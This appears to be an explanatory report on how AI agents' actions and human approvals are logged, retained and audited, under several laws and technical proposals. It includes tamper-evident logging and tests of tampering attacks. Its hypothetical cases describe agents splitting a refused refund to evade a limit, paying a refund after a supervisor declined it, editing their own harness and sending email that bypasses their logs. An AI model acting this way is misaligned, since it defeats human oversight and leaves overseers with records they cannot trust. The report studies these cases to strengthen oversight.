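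Under the statute behind the regulations, *Government Code section 12946* as published by Public.Law, an employer commits an unlawful practice if it fails to keep applications and personnel records for four years. Once the employer learns that someone has filed a verified complaint against it, it must also stop deleting records, even old ones, until a later date that the statute sets. A wilful breach can bring up to six months in a county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 12976*.

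This penalty less clearly applies to a missing agent log. The statute lists applications and personnel, membership and referral files. The regulations added automated-decision data, and a defendant in a criminal case could argue that the penalty covers only the records the legislature listed. An employer that deleted the CV together with the agent's score could not make that argument about the CV.

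### China: network logs and guidance on agents

China's Cybersecurity Law applies to network operators, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. The Shanghai office runs a company network, so it must log the network's operation and any security events, and keep those logs for at least six months. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 left this period unchanged.

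A network log is a poor record of what an agent decided. It might show that the harness contacted the model company at 09:11 and that the mail server sent forty messages at 09:12, but not what the messages contained or whether a recruiter had approved them. However, network equipment writes the log independently of the harness. If the log includes staff sign-ins, as a security log normally would, an investigator could check approval entries against it. The EU AI Act lets companies delete such records, so in this respect the older, more general Chinese rule better preserves independent evidence.

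The same law requires operators to prevent network data from being stolen or tampered with. Logs are network data, so the duty covers them, but the law leaves the method to the operator. An ordinary access restriction might satisfy the duty, though it would not stop an administrator with the right password from tampering with the logs. If a company fails to keep its logs, the authorities can warn it, fine it and order it to correct the problem, but they do not have to treat the agent's actions as unapproved.

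A second Chinese logging duty is much narrower. Rules in force since September 2025 require service providers to label AI-generated content, but a user may ask for a version without the visible label. The provider can agree if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling, and it must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. In the recruitment example, this duty would fall on the vendor if it offers its service to the public. The log would identify the customer that asked for unlabelled letters, but it would not have to identify the recruiter who approved sending them.

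In 2026 China also issued several documents specifically about agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies published guidelines in May to standardise the use of agents and promote their development. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes them as a top-down approach that prioritises 19 fields of use, including healthcare, the courts and banking. The guidelines call for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. This register would help an investigator identify the agent that sent the rejections, but it would not record each action or approval.

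On 1 July, China issued security guidelines specifically for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The national computer emergency team has separately advised users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to set up a complete system for auditing operational logs. Under version 2.0 of China's broader AI safety framework, operators of large-model services were to log system and user activity, which would include a click on "approve". The government issued version 3.0 in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

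Documents like these set policy or give technical advice, and do not normally carry fines. A company that ignored a recommendation to have users confirm certain actions would face a penalty only if it also broke a binding law. However, a Chinese regulator could use the documents as a benchmark when deciding whether a company had protected its network properly.

### Singapore: detailed advice that nobody has to follow

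Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to define when a person must approve an agent's next step, and to extend identity management to agents so that someone is accountable for each one. To follow this advice, the logistics company could require a person to approve every batch of rejections. It could also give the agent its own account, which would make clear whether the agent or its user had acted.

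The 2026 Singapore Consensus goes into more detail about logs. It came out of a meeting that Singapore convened in May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. Its main report covers research priorities, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both while it runs and afterwards. The companion report divides the work as follows:

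- **Agent developers** build the logging system. It should capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.
- **Deployers** adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs, make them tamper-evident and monitor them for problems.
- **Whoever runs the orchestration layer**, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

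A log that includes rejected plans could expose the agent that splits a refused $1,200 refund into three of $400. The developers' list does not include approvals, which fall under a separate principle on traceable identity. Under that principle, developers should design agents that carry verifiable proof of who authorised them and for what. A developer that followed only the auditability principle could build a log that records every tool call but not who approved it. Following both principles would produce something close to the grants described earlier, though a general authorisation to "handle recruitment" would not prove that anyone approved a particular batch.

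The division of labour has a weakness in disputes about sign-off because the deployer is responsible for protecting the log and is often the party under suspicion. It works much better if the developer builds in a way to send checkpoints to an outside party as the agent runs.

Neither the EU's Article 12 nor California's regulations require logs to be tamper-evident. The Consensus therefore overstates current law when it concludes that regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The companion report cites Article 12 in support of that conclusion.

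| Question | California: employment regulations | China: Cybersecurity Law | Singapore: agent framework and Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the deployer? | Yes, for employment decisions | Yes, as a network operator | No |
| Must the log show who approved an action? | No, but the deployer must keep an approval that someone recorded | No | No; the advice covers approval points and proof of authorisation |
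| Must the log be protected against change? | Only through the general duty to preserve it | Yes, in general terms; no set method | The Consensus advises deployers to make it tamper-evident |
| What follows if it is missing? | Possible unlawful practice; a wilful breach of the statute is a crime | Correction order, warning or fine | No penalty under either document |

### One agent in three offices

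Suppose the agent rejects one applicant each in Los Angeles, Shanghai and Singapore on 3 March 2028, and in October all three applicants ask whether a person approved the decision. The Los Angeles office is still required to have the score, the rejection and any approval the harness recorded. In Shanghai, the six-month retention period for network logs ended in September, so the office may have deleted the sign-in records that could have confirmed or contradicted the approval. In Singapore, the answer depends on what the company chose to log and how long it chose to keep the logs.

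The company could use one log design everywhere and vary only the retention period. The Consensus's list is the best starting point for the contents because it is the most detailed of the three, but the company would have to add the approver's account, the time of approval and the exact batch approved. It makes sense to add these fields before the agent starts work, because keeping logs for four years doesn't help if the harness never recorded the approval.

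Applying California's four-year retention period to every office would be simpler, but it could conflict with data-protection laws in China and Singapore, which limit how long a company may keep personal data. The company would need a reason to hold a Shanghai applicant's CV until 2032, and California's requirement is unlikely to be enough. Chinese rules on exporting personal data may also restrict copying the Shanghai log to a central server abroad. A separate log server in each country, run by people who do not manage recruitment, would avoid most of these problems and still give investigators a record outside the harness.

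The deletion software also needs an override, because when a verified complaint arrives in Los Angeles, the company must immediately stop deleting the relevant records, including those the vendor holds. A vendor with one automatic deletion schedule for all its customers may be unable to pause deletion for just one of them, so the company should test the override before signing the contract.

These duties can also change when the agent's job changes. If the company lets the same agent pay suppliers, California's employment regulations will not cover the payments, however large. China's network-log duty will continue as before, and Singapore's advice will apply to the payments as it did to the rejections.

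## Checking the claim that a person approves every email

The laws and guidelines covered so far contain little about how an outsider could check a company's claim that people approve what its agent does. Zhao and colleagues propose a method and apply it to a teaching example, with invented records, in which a firm says "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent reads, summarises and emails the documents in one case folder, and its task involves a single outside lawyer. Zhao and colleagues ran no agent and measured nothing, so the example can show how the method works but not how often real claims would pass.

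In the example, one email contradicts the firm's claim. Even without that email, the claim would be unproven, because the records don't show whether a person approved two others.

### Rewriting the claim

The firm's sentence does not specify what counts as approval, which months it covers or where an auditor should look. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable only if someone has fixed four things before reading any record, and if the auditor can actually obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails at once. The email claim passes after a rewrite:

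| Element | Entry for the email claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and their writers | Agent log (the agent); grant log (the authorization server); delivery log (the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through) |
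| Decision rule | One of three verdicts, defined below |

The verdicts are:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one email covered by the claim broke the policy. Where the breach is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records captured every email covered by the claim, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable**, in all other cases. The auditor must then name the missing record.

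Fixing the rule in advance stops the firm from looking at the logs and then choosing whichever meaning of "approve" fits them. The idea comes from accountancy. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner asks before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Zhao and colleagues leave out two other parts of professional practice, sampling and materiality (the size at which an error matters), so their rule is stricter than an ordinary audit. One unapproved email in ten thousand contradicts the claim, and checking a sample of fifty can never support it.

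The rewritten claim is also narrower than the firm's sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent that pasted a confidential document into the body of such an email would not break P-7. It also allows batch approvals, in which one grant may list several documents for one recipient. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage them to trust the system without checking, while a grant for a defined batch can still be checked. But a customer who reads "a person approves every external email" probably expects something stricter, and should compare the two versions before relying on a verdict.

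Vague claims are common elsewhere in the industry. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable. Ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons the rest were not. Those claims were about models, so the figure does not directly measure how verifiable claims about approvals are.

### Five states of the evidence

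Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves one outside lawyer. This helps the auditor judge risk, but a configuration does not record emails, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether a person approved every email in March.

With all three logs, the auditor can check individual emails. For the email labelled tx-19, sent on 4 March, the records fit together:

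1. At 10:02:11 the authorization server recorded that the user Alvarez approved grant g-5531 for a particular recipient and attachment hash.
2. At 10:02:14 the agent logged the email and named that grant.
3. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway logged the delivery, with a hash that it had computed itself.

The recipient and hash match in all three records, and the grant was valid at the time, so tx-19 complied with P-7. The claim holds only if the records also match for every other email the agent sent that month.

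On 6 March the agent sent tx-23, with an attachment, to press@example.net. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under Alvarez's account but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the hashes match. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant that covers this email. So tx-23 broke P-7, and the verdict on the March claim is "contradicted".

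The agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a shared label that lets an auditor match entries for the same email across logs. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Alvarez may have approved a grant during that hour, so tx-31 is undecidable, and reporting a breach would treat a missing record as a missing approval. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

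This treatment gives a careless firm an advantage, because losing the grant log can change the result from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear that uncertainty and whether a gap in the records should ever count as a violation.

The lost hour could also affect tx-23, if it fell before that email and a grant from that hour could still have been valid when the email was sent. The case doesn't include a date for tx-31, though its higher number suggests it came later than tx-23. Short-lived grants would limit the problem. If every grant expired after ten minutes, the auditor would need a complete grant log only for the ten minutes before each email.

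The last state involves an email missing from the agent's log. The log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the case is still undecidable because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent.

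Zhao and colleagues suggest having the gateway record which client program sent each email. The firm could instead extend P-7 to every email from the agent's account, whoever sent it. The fourth email would then contradict the claim, provided the grant log was complete. The firm would also have a good reason to keep its staff out of the account.

### Why a click in the chat window is not a grant

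The verdict on tx-23 holds even though someone using Alvarez's account apparently confirmed the email. The agent's own interface displayed the question, received the answer and wrote the entry, so a faulty or deliberately deceptive interface could have produced the entry without a click.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the IETF draft on agent identity described earlier, likewise require a grant behind any such confirmation. The usual way for a user to give an agent such a grant has four steps:

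1. The agent sends the user to the authorization server, typically in a web browser.
2. The user signs in to the server, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and approves the requested access.
3. The server returns a code to the agent.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the system it wants to use.

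The server receives the sign-in and approval from the user, so its record of the approval does not depend on what the agent reports. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, partly because a malicious document could trick the model into revealing them.

The draft describes a second procedure, in which an agent obtains a token on its own behalf using only its own credentials. The server's log would then contain a genuine grant that no person had approved. P-7 excludes such grants, which an auditor could mistake for a sign-off if they checked only that a grant existed.

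P-7 makes tx-23 a violation by requiring an approved grant for every external attachment. The draft leaves each organisation to write its own policies. If the firm's policy had accepted clicks in the chat window, the auditor would have had to decide whether this click was real, and the only evidence for it would have come from the agent. Kasselman and colleagues wrote the draft as individuals. An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which is still in progress.

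Agents often discover in the middle of a task that they need permission. According to the draft, its phone approval method is poorly suited to these requests and may need more design work. Until then, some developers will probably keep using the chat window for these requests, and their logs will contain more entries like the one for tx-23.

Other drafts propose better records of the approval itself. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the authorization server sign a record of the text the user saw, how the user confirmed it and when. This matters for P-7 because nobody can recognise a document from its hash, so Alvarez's approval is only as informed as the description on the screen. However, the draft's confirmation methods range from a hardware key to "implicit consent", so an auditor would need to check that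 field before counting the record as a person's approval.

Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes two signed records, one tied to the exact content of the request that the system authorised and the other covering what the agent then sent. Comparing them would expose a switched attachment. But the field for the person the agent acts for is optional, and the existing implementation leaves it empty. Such a record could prove that the system allowed this exact email without showing that a person had approved it.

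### Two histories with the same records

Zhao and colleagues also prove why the three verdicts are so unequal. In their model, a history is everything that happened in March, together with the records it left. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true. The central argument is short:

1. Take two histories that leave identical records, and suppose that the claim is true in one and false in the other.
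2. The rule reads only the records, so it must return the same verdict for both.
3. "Supported" would be wrong for the history in which the claim is false. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the one in which it is true.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" for both.

For example, suppose an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In another history, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves *c* out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees *a* and *b* in both cases, so the verdict must be "undecidable" even for a firm that did everything right. If the gateway's log contains *c*, the auditor can tell the two histories apart.

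Refuting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email, and the complete grant log contains no grant for it. In every history that fits those records, the agent sent that email without a grant, so the verdict "contradicted" is safe. This holds however many other emails were properly approved, because the claim is about every email.

To return "supported", the auditor must rule out every history with a hidden violation. If the agent could send an unapproved email in March without changing any independent record, it could also omit that email from its own log. The auditor would then have the same records as if the email had never been sent and the claim were true. By the argument above, the verdict must be "undecidable". The agent's log can therefore never support the claim on its own, however carefully the firm kept it.

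Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not reveal an email that the agent never logged, because the omission alters none of the entries they protect. A firm that advertises complete logs therefore cannot show that they are complete without a record that the agent does not write.

The proof for approvals follows the same pattern. Suppose a grant records only that Alvarez allowed the agent to email documents on 4 March. In one case, Alvarez approved sending a contract to the outside lawyer, and the agent sent it. In another, Alvarez approved a different document, and the agent sent the contract anyway. The grant is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the independent records must show that a person approved this recipient and this attachment, so P-7 requires the grant to name both.

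For a "supported" verdict, these conditions must hold and the agent must also have no way to send email without going through the gateway. If the agent could open a webmail site in a browser, the gateway might record every email that passed through it and still miss others the agent sent.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the authorization server and the gateway are accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. In the example, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both are separate from the agent's team, but they work for the same firm, which has an interest in the result. If an administrator added a backdated grant for tx-23, a forbidden email would appear to comply. If the server dropped a genuine grant, the auditor would wrongly report a violation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation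 in their own proposal, where the server's signature is strong evidence only for someone who trusts the server.

Logs can also be wrong without anyone falsifying them. The server logged the approval of tx-19 four seconds before the gateway logged its delivery. If the server's clock was five seconds behind the gateway's, Alvarez approved the email one second after it was delivered. Having the gateway check the grant before it delivers an email would largely remove this dependence on clocks. Such checks need not slow an agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool that some of them developed to check an agent's tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, not including the time a person takes to answer.

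The proofs also assume that the agent and its team may omit emails from the log but never log one that the agent did not send. This is plausible in most cases, because an invented email only gives the firm more to explain, but a software fault or an employee with something to hide could create a false entry. The gateway shows that tx-23 left the firm, but only the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. If an employee had emailed the file to the press and then written an entry blaming the agent, "contradicted" would be the wrong verdict. Without this assumption, tx-23 would be as undecidable as the fourth email until the gateway identified the sender. The assumption does not cover approvals, and the model allows the agent's log to contain a confirmation that nobody gave.

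Finally, the model treats every approval the server records as the account holder's. If a colleague had used Alvarez's unlocked computer to approve grant g-5531, all three records for tx-19 would look the same. Without the assumption that account holders make their own approvals, the argument about identical records would apply, and no log of account activity could support a claim about what a particular person approved. The verdict on tx-23 would still hold, because it depends on there being no grant. So an auditor needs to trust the firm's sign-in system to confirm that people approved the emails, but not to find an email that lacked a grant.

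No one knows how well auditors would apply the method to messy real records. Zhao and colleagues describe a test but have not run it. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or entire logs, and re-sign the shortened agent log. They would then count the correct verdicts and the false findings of contradiction, and time each check.

### When the log format lacks a field

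The gaps around tx-31 affect one email, but a field missing from the log's format affects every email and every policy that depends on that field. This is the problem behind Nian and colleagues' proof, mentioned earlier. If the firm also forbids emails to competitors, to personal addresses and to anyone on the other side of a lawsuit, but no log records recipients, nobody can check those three rules or P-7.

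Nian and colleagues concede that the proof is not deep. It follows almost directly from their definition, under which a policy is decidable only if the auditor can recover every field it requires from the relevant entries.

The definition is also slightly too strict. If a complete grant log contained no grants for March or the period before it, every external email with an attachment would break P-7, and the auditor would not need to know the recipients. Usually, though, the log contains many grants for different people and documents, and the missing field prevents the auditor from reaching a verdict.

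The IETF draft requires tamper-evident audit logs and sets their minimum contents, including the agent, the user, the tool, the action requested, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao and colleagues note that this list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only the minimum could show that the agent asked to send an email on Alvarez's behalf and that the server allowed it. It would not show where the email went or what was attached, so P-7 would normally be undecidable.

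Whether an auditor can decide compliance from the records is one of five dimensions of auditability in Nian and colleagues' framework. Each corresponds to a question that the auditor has to answer, as tx-23 illustrates:

| Dimension | Question | Answer for tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | After a confirmation in the chat window, with no grant |
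| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | No, it broke P-7 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The agent acted under Alvarez's account; Alvarez's intent and the legal responsibility remain open |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the records? | The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint; the other two logs have separate writers |

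Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability partly by the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and partly by the share of necessary fields that survive for each of them. A log that contains only "email sent" for every email scores 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. To measure context, they consider both how many phases of a run are missing and how long those phases were, because a log that lacks one phase may have lost a single step or a thousand.

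Nian and colleagues argue only informally that there are exactly five dimensions, and they do not say what score is good enough for a particular use. They have not fully audited a real system on all five. Their framework also covers only rules that a computer can check from recorded fields, such as whether a grant names the recipient. It cannot be used to check whether a document reveals a client's identity. If Alvarez approved sending the wrong file to the right lawyer, the recipient and hash would match in every record, and the email would comply with P-7.

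## Tamper-evident logs: the Agent Flight Recorder

In the email example, nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint for the agent's log, so the firm could have rewritten the log undetected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that automatically publishes checkpoints on a public blockchain, typically after every 100 entries. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. If someone later changes a supervisor's refusal into an approval, an outsider can detect the change. The system does not guarantee that the refusal, or the refund, ever reached the log.

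### Eight fields for each action

The recorder intercepts the agent's tool calls and writes one entry for each. Suppose the shop's supervisor declined the $1,200 refund and the agent paid it anyway. An accurate entry would look roughly like this:

| Field | Contents | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Issue refund, order 8841, $1,200 |
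| Policy evaluation | The rules checked, their verdicts and the policy version | Refund limit, version 3: ask a person |
| Human approval | Whether a person agreed, who, when, and the question shown | Declined by the supervisor's account at 14:31 |
| Execution | The exact call that ran | Refund of $1,200 |
| Effects | The result or error | Success |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents and tool outputs used; test or live environment | Customer's message, order history; live |
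| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent, its tool wrappers and its add-ons | Three hashes |
| Delegation provenance | Any other agent that requested the action, and its authority | None |

This entry alone would show that the agent operated unattended, because it acted after a refusal. The separate fields for intent and execution would also reveal a harness that changed the amount between the proposal and the payment. The policy version and code hashes could show which permission rules were in force, even if the agent had edited its own harness.

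The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers from logging it. The log would therefore lack the rejected plans that the Singapore Consensus recommends developers keep.

If the harness supplies the approval field as plain text, the recorder will protect a false approval from tampering just as it would a real one. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that production systems fill the field with a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, much like a grant from an authorization server.

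### From entries to a published root

The recorder protects the entries in five steps:

1. It converts each entry into a standard sequence of bytes, so that the same content always produces the same hash.
2. It adds the hash of the previous entry, which creates a hash chain.
3. After 100 entries it closes the batch and builds a **Merkle tree**. It hashes the entries' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This is the Merkle root, and a change to any entry in the batch changes it.
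4. It combines the Merkle root with the previous batch's result. In symbols, R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>), where M<sub>t</sub> is the Merkle root of batch *t*, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The first batch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous result. If someone removes a whole batch, the next one no longer fits.
5. It sends R<sub>t</sub>, which is 32 bytes long, to a small program on the blockchain. The program stores it with the batch number, the sender's address, the time and a pointer to the previous root. This step is called **anchoring**.

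The recorder keeps customer data off the blockchain. It encrypts the full entries and stores them elsewhere, and the chain and tree contain only short records with a hash of each entry's contents. Each entry has its own key, so the shop could let an auditor read three entries out of a thousand.

Encryption also eases the conflict with data-protection law, because destroying an entry's key makes its contents unreadable but leaves the chain intact. But the software can recompute that key from the batch key, so the shop would have to destroy or replace the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the GDPR. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions from a separate machine, similarly erases the encrypted contents after the retention period. It keeps the hash and outcome of every decision, so a company could still prove that its system had allowed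 an action.

### One edited entry in a batch of four

Suppose a batch has four entries, and an employee changes "declined" to "approved" in the second. Real hashes in this system have 64 characters, but the invented ones below have two.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit | Hash after the employee repairs the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent looks up order 8841 | 3f | 3f | 3f |
| 2. Agent refunds $1,200 | a1 | 9e | 9e |
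| 3. Agent emails the customer | b7 | b7 | 4d |
| 4. Agent closes the complaint | 5c | 5c | e0 |

Entry 3 still contains a1 as the hash of entry 2, but that hash is now 9e, so anyone who checks the chain will find the mismatch. To hide it, the employee writes 9e into entry 3. That changes entry 3's own hash to 4d, so the employee must also write 4d into entry 4. The hashes in the four entries then match again.

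In the original tree, 3f and a1 together gave 62, b7 and 5c gave 08, and those two results gave the Merkle root d4. The recorder combined d4 with the previous batch's root, 7a, to get c9, which it published. The repaired entries lead to a different result, say f6. The employee can rebuild everything on the shop's computers but cannot replace c9 on the blockchain.

The tree also lets the shop prove what one entry contained without revealing the others. For entry 2, it would hand over the original record and the hashes 3f, 08 and 7a. The customer's lawyer would compute a1 from the record, use the supplied hashes to compute 62, d4 and c9, and compare c9 with the published root. To read "declined", the lawyer would also need the decrypted contents, whose hash is in the record.

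These proofs stay short as logs grow, because doubling the number of entries adds one hash to each proof. A proof for one entry in a batch of 100 needs seven hashes from the tree. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system for agents on personal computers that puts its whole log in one tree. With 10,000 entries in the log, a proof for one of them takes 448 bytes, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

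### Attacks at ten positions

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 entries and attacked it at ten positions, eight spread through the interior and two at the end. They edited and deleted entries, swapped neighbouring ones and created forks. A fork is a pair of logs with the same beginning and different endings, which a dishonest operator could show to different people.

| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
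|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain detected changes at nine of ten positions in the log. It missed only the last entry, because a chain detects a change through the hash stored in the next entry, and no entry follows the last one. Logs without a hash chain revealed none of the attacks, and no version raised a false alarm. The 90% detection rate is a share of positions and does not estimate how often real tampering would be detected.

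A separate test points to the same weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, used a signed log that revealed altered entries and forged signatures, but not the deletion of entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. This weakness matters most to the shop just after a disputed refund, when the refund is among the latest entries.

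The Merkle tree covers the last entry once its batch closes. The 10,000 test entries filled exactly 100 batches, so all of them were covered. In a live log, up to 99 recent entries may be waiting for their batch to close, and the last of these would still be exposed to undetected tampering.

The middle column also depends on the attacker leaving the stored tree alone. Someone with full control of the machine could also rebuild the tree, or delete the last batch and its root. *aiAuthZ* has the same limitation. A privileged user can rewrite its entire log, and only an outside checkpoint would reveal the change.

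Forks also need an outside anchor, because a reader who sees only one version of the log can't detect them. Suppose the shop shows a regulator a log in which the supervisor declined the refund, and shows its insurer one in which the supervisor approved it. Each log has a valid chain and a valid tree, so each passes when checked alone. In the test, Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored one version and compared the other with the published roots, and all ten forks failed the comparison.

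The regulator and the insurer must also know which blockchain address belongs to the shop's recorder. Otherwise the shop could publish each version from a different address. The proposed remedy is for operators to announce the address beforehand, for example in a signed document. If an operator then publishes two roots for the same batch from that address, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

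### Time, storage and blockchain fees

With all the protections on, the median time to record an event was 47.6 microseconds, about 27 more than the 20.3 for plain logging. The paper's abstract gives the total, about 48 microseconds, as the time the system "adds". Each event took 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 in the plain log.

The slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the recorder builds the tree and signs a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. In a real deployment, it could submit the transaction in the background.

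Anchoring 100,000 events costs about $2.30 under the paper's assumptions. Blockchains measure computation in units called gas, which users pay for in a digital currency, here ether. One gwei is a billionth of an ether.

- 100,000 events ÷ 100 per batch = 1,000 anchors
- 1,000 anchors × 91,800 gas = 91.8 million gas
- 91.8 million gas × 0.01 gwei = 918,000 gwei, or 0.000918 ether
- 0.000918 ether × $2,500 = $2.295

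Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the gas used by 100 transactions on a test network, but the two prices are assumptions, and the cost depends heavily on the gas price. The 0.01 gwei price is for a "layer 2" network, which handles transactions cheaply and relies on Ethereum, a larger blockchain, for final settlement. At 30 gwei on Ethereum itself, the same anchors would cost $6,885.

Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for undetected changes. If an agent produces one event a second, a batch of 100 closes after 100 seconds. Batches of ten would close after ten seconds but raise the price to $22.95. A refund agent that takes only 20 actions an hour would need five hours to fill a batch of 100, so an employee could have up to five hours to alter a refusal undetected. The shop would do better to close batches on a timer.

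### What anchoring leaves unproved

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, but these contained only 38 events, and none was an approval. The runs support the finding that recording is fast, but they don't show whether the approval field works with real supervisors and harnesses.

The system protects only entries that the recorder wrote before an attacker took over the machine. After that, the attacker can write false entries, and the recorder will chain and anchor them normally. Brömme (2026) explains in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that an anchor proves a digest existed by the time it was anchored, but not that the logging software captured the real event. A compromised logger could suppress a message and anchor a harmless substitute.

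An operator can also rewrite its log before anchoring it to the blockchain. Delaying the anchor gives the operator more time to do this, so someone outside has to watch for late anchors. If the operator loses the encrypted contents and has no other copy, the blockchain will prove only that a log existed.

The recorder's most serious limit in a dispute over sign-off is that an action may bypass it entirely. A missing batch breaks the sequence of roots, but an action that never reached the recorder leaves no gap within a batch. This is a practical example of the earlier proof that integrity does not guarantee completeness.

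Attested hardware could narrow this gap. Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and issue a signed statement that identifies the exact code running there. If the gateway for tool calls ran in such an area, an auditor could check, without relying on the operator's word, that it was the published version and that nobody had disabled its logging. Someone could still steal the key that signs the statements or find a route outside the protected area. The payment system would also have to refuse any refund that didn't come through the gateway, because attestation doesn't cover calls that bypass it.

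Bindschaedler and colleagues leave attested hardware to future work, and so does Zhang. PunkGo prevents an agent from altering its log but does not protect the log from someone with full administrative rights on the computer. On a personal computer, that person is usually the agent's user.

### Recording before the agent acts

A Flight Recorder entry includes the effects of an action, so the recorder can finish it only after the action. If the machine crashes just after a refund, the recorder may never write the entry. A gateway that runs the tool only after safely storing the request and the approval would at least leave a record of the attempt.

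Tests of Aegis, the checking tool mentioned earlier, suggest that this is practical. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports that on a local deployment the tool added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and that the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for only 1% of calls. By comparison, a language model commonly takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

If Aegis rates a call as high-risk, it pauses the agent and shows a reviewer the tool and its full arguments. The reviewer clicks "Allow" or "Block", and Aegis records the decision in a signed hash chain. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, and it cannot detect calls that bypass its software.

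The 8.3 milliseconds cover checking the call, including a round trip to the gateway, but Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or storing the record among the steps they timed. Measurements and estimates from other systems suggest that these steps would add little time. The Flight Recorder's median of about 48 microseconds includes hashing. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds tool checks into an operating system's kernel, estimates that saving each record so that it survives a restart would take about one millisecond. Its designers considered that delay significant and left the feature out. For an agent that waits seconds for its model, an extra millisecond seems worthwhile to avoid losing the last approval in a crash.

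A gateway can be fast and still fail to record some calls. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions on agents, proposes testing for this by restarting the gateway and interrupting its decision service, then comparing the log with the calls that reached the receiving systems. Any missing record would count as a defect. No results have been reported.

### Alternatives to a blockchain

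A blockchain is only one place to keep a checkpoint. The alternatives differ mainly in whom an investigator has to trust:

| Method | How it works | Whom the investigator must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage system refuses to change or delete saved entries | Whoever controls the storage |
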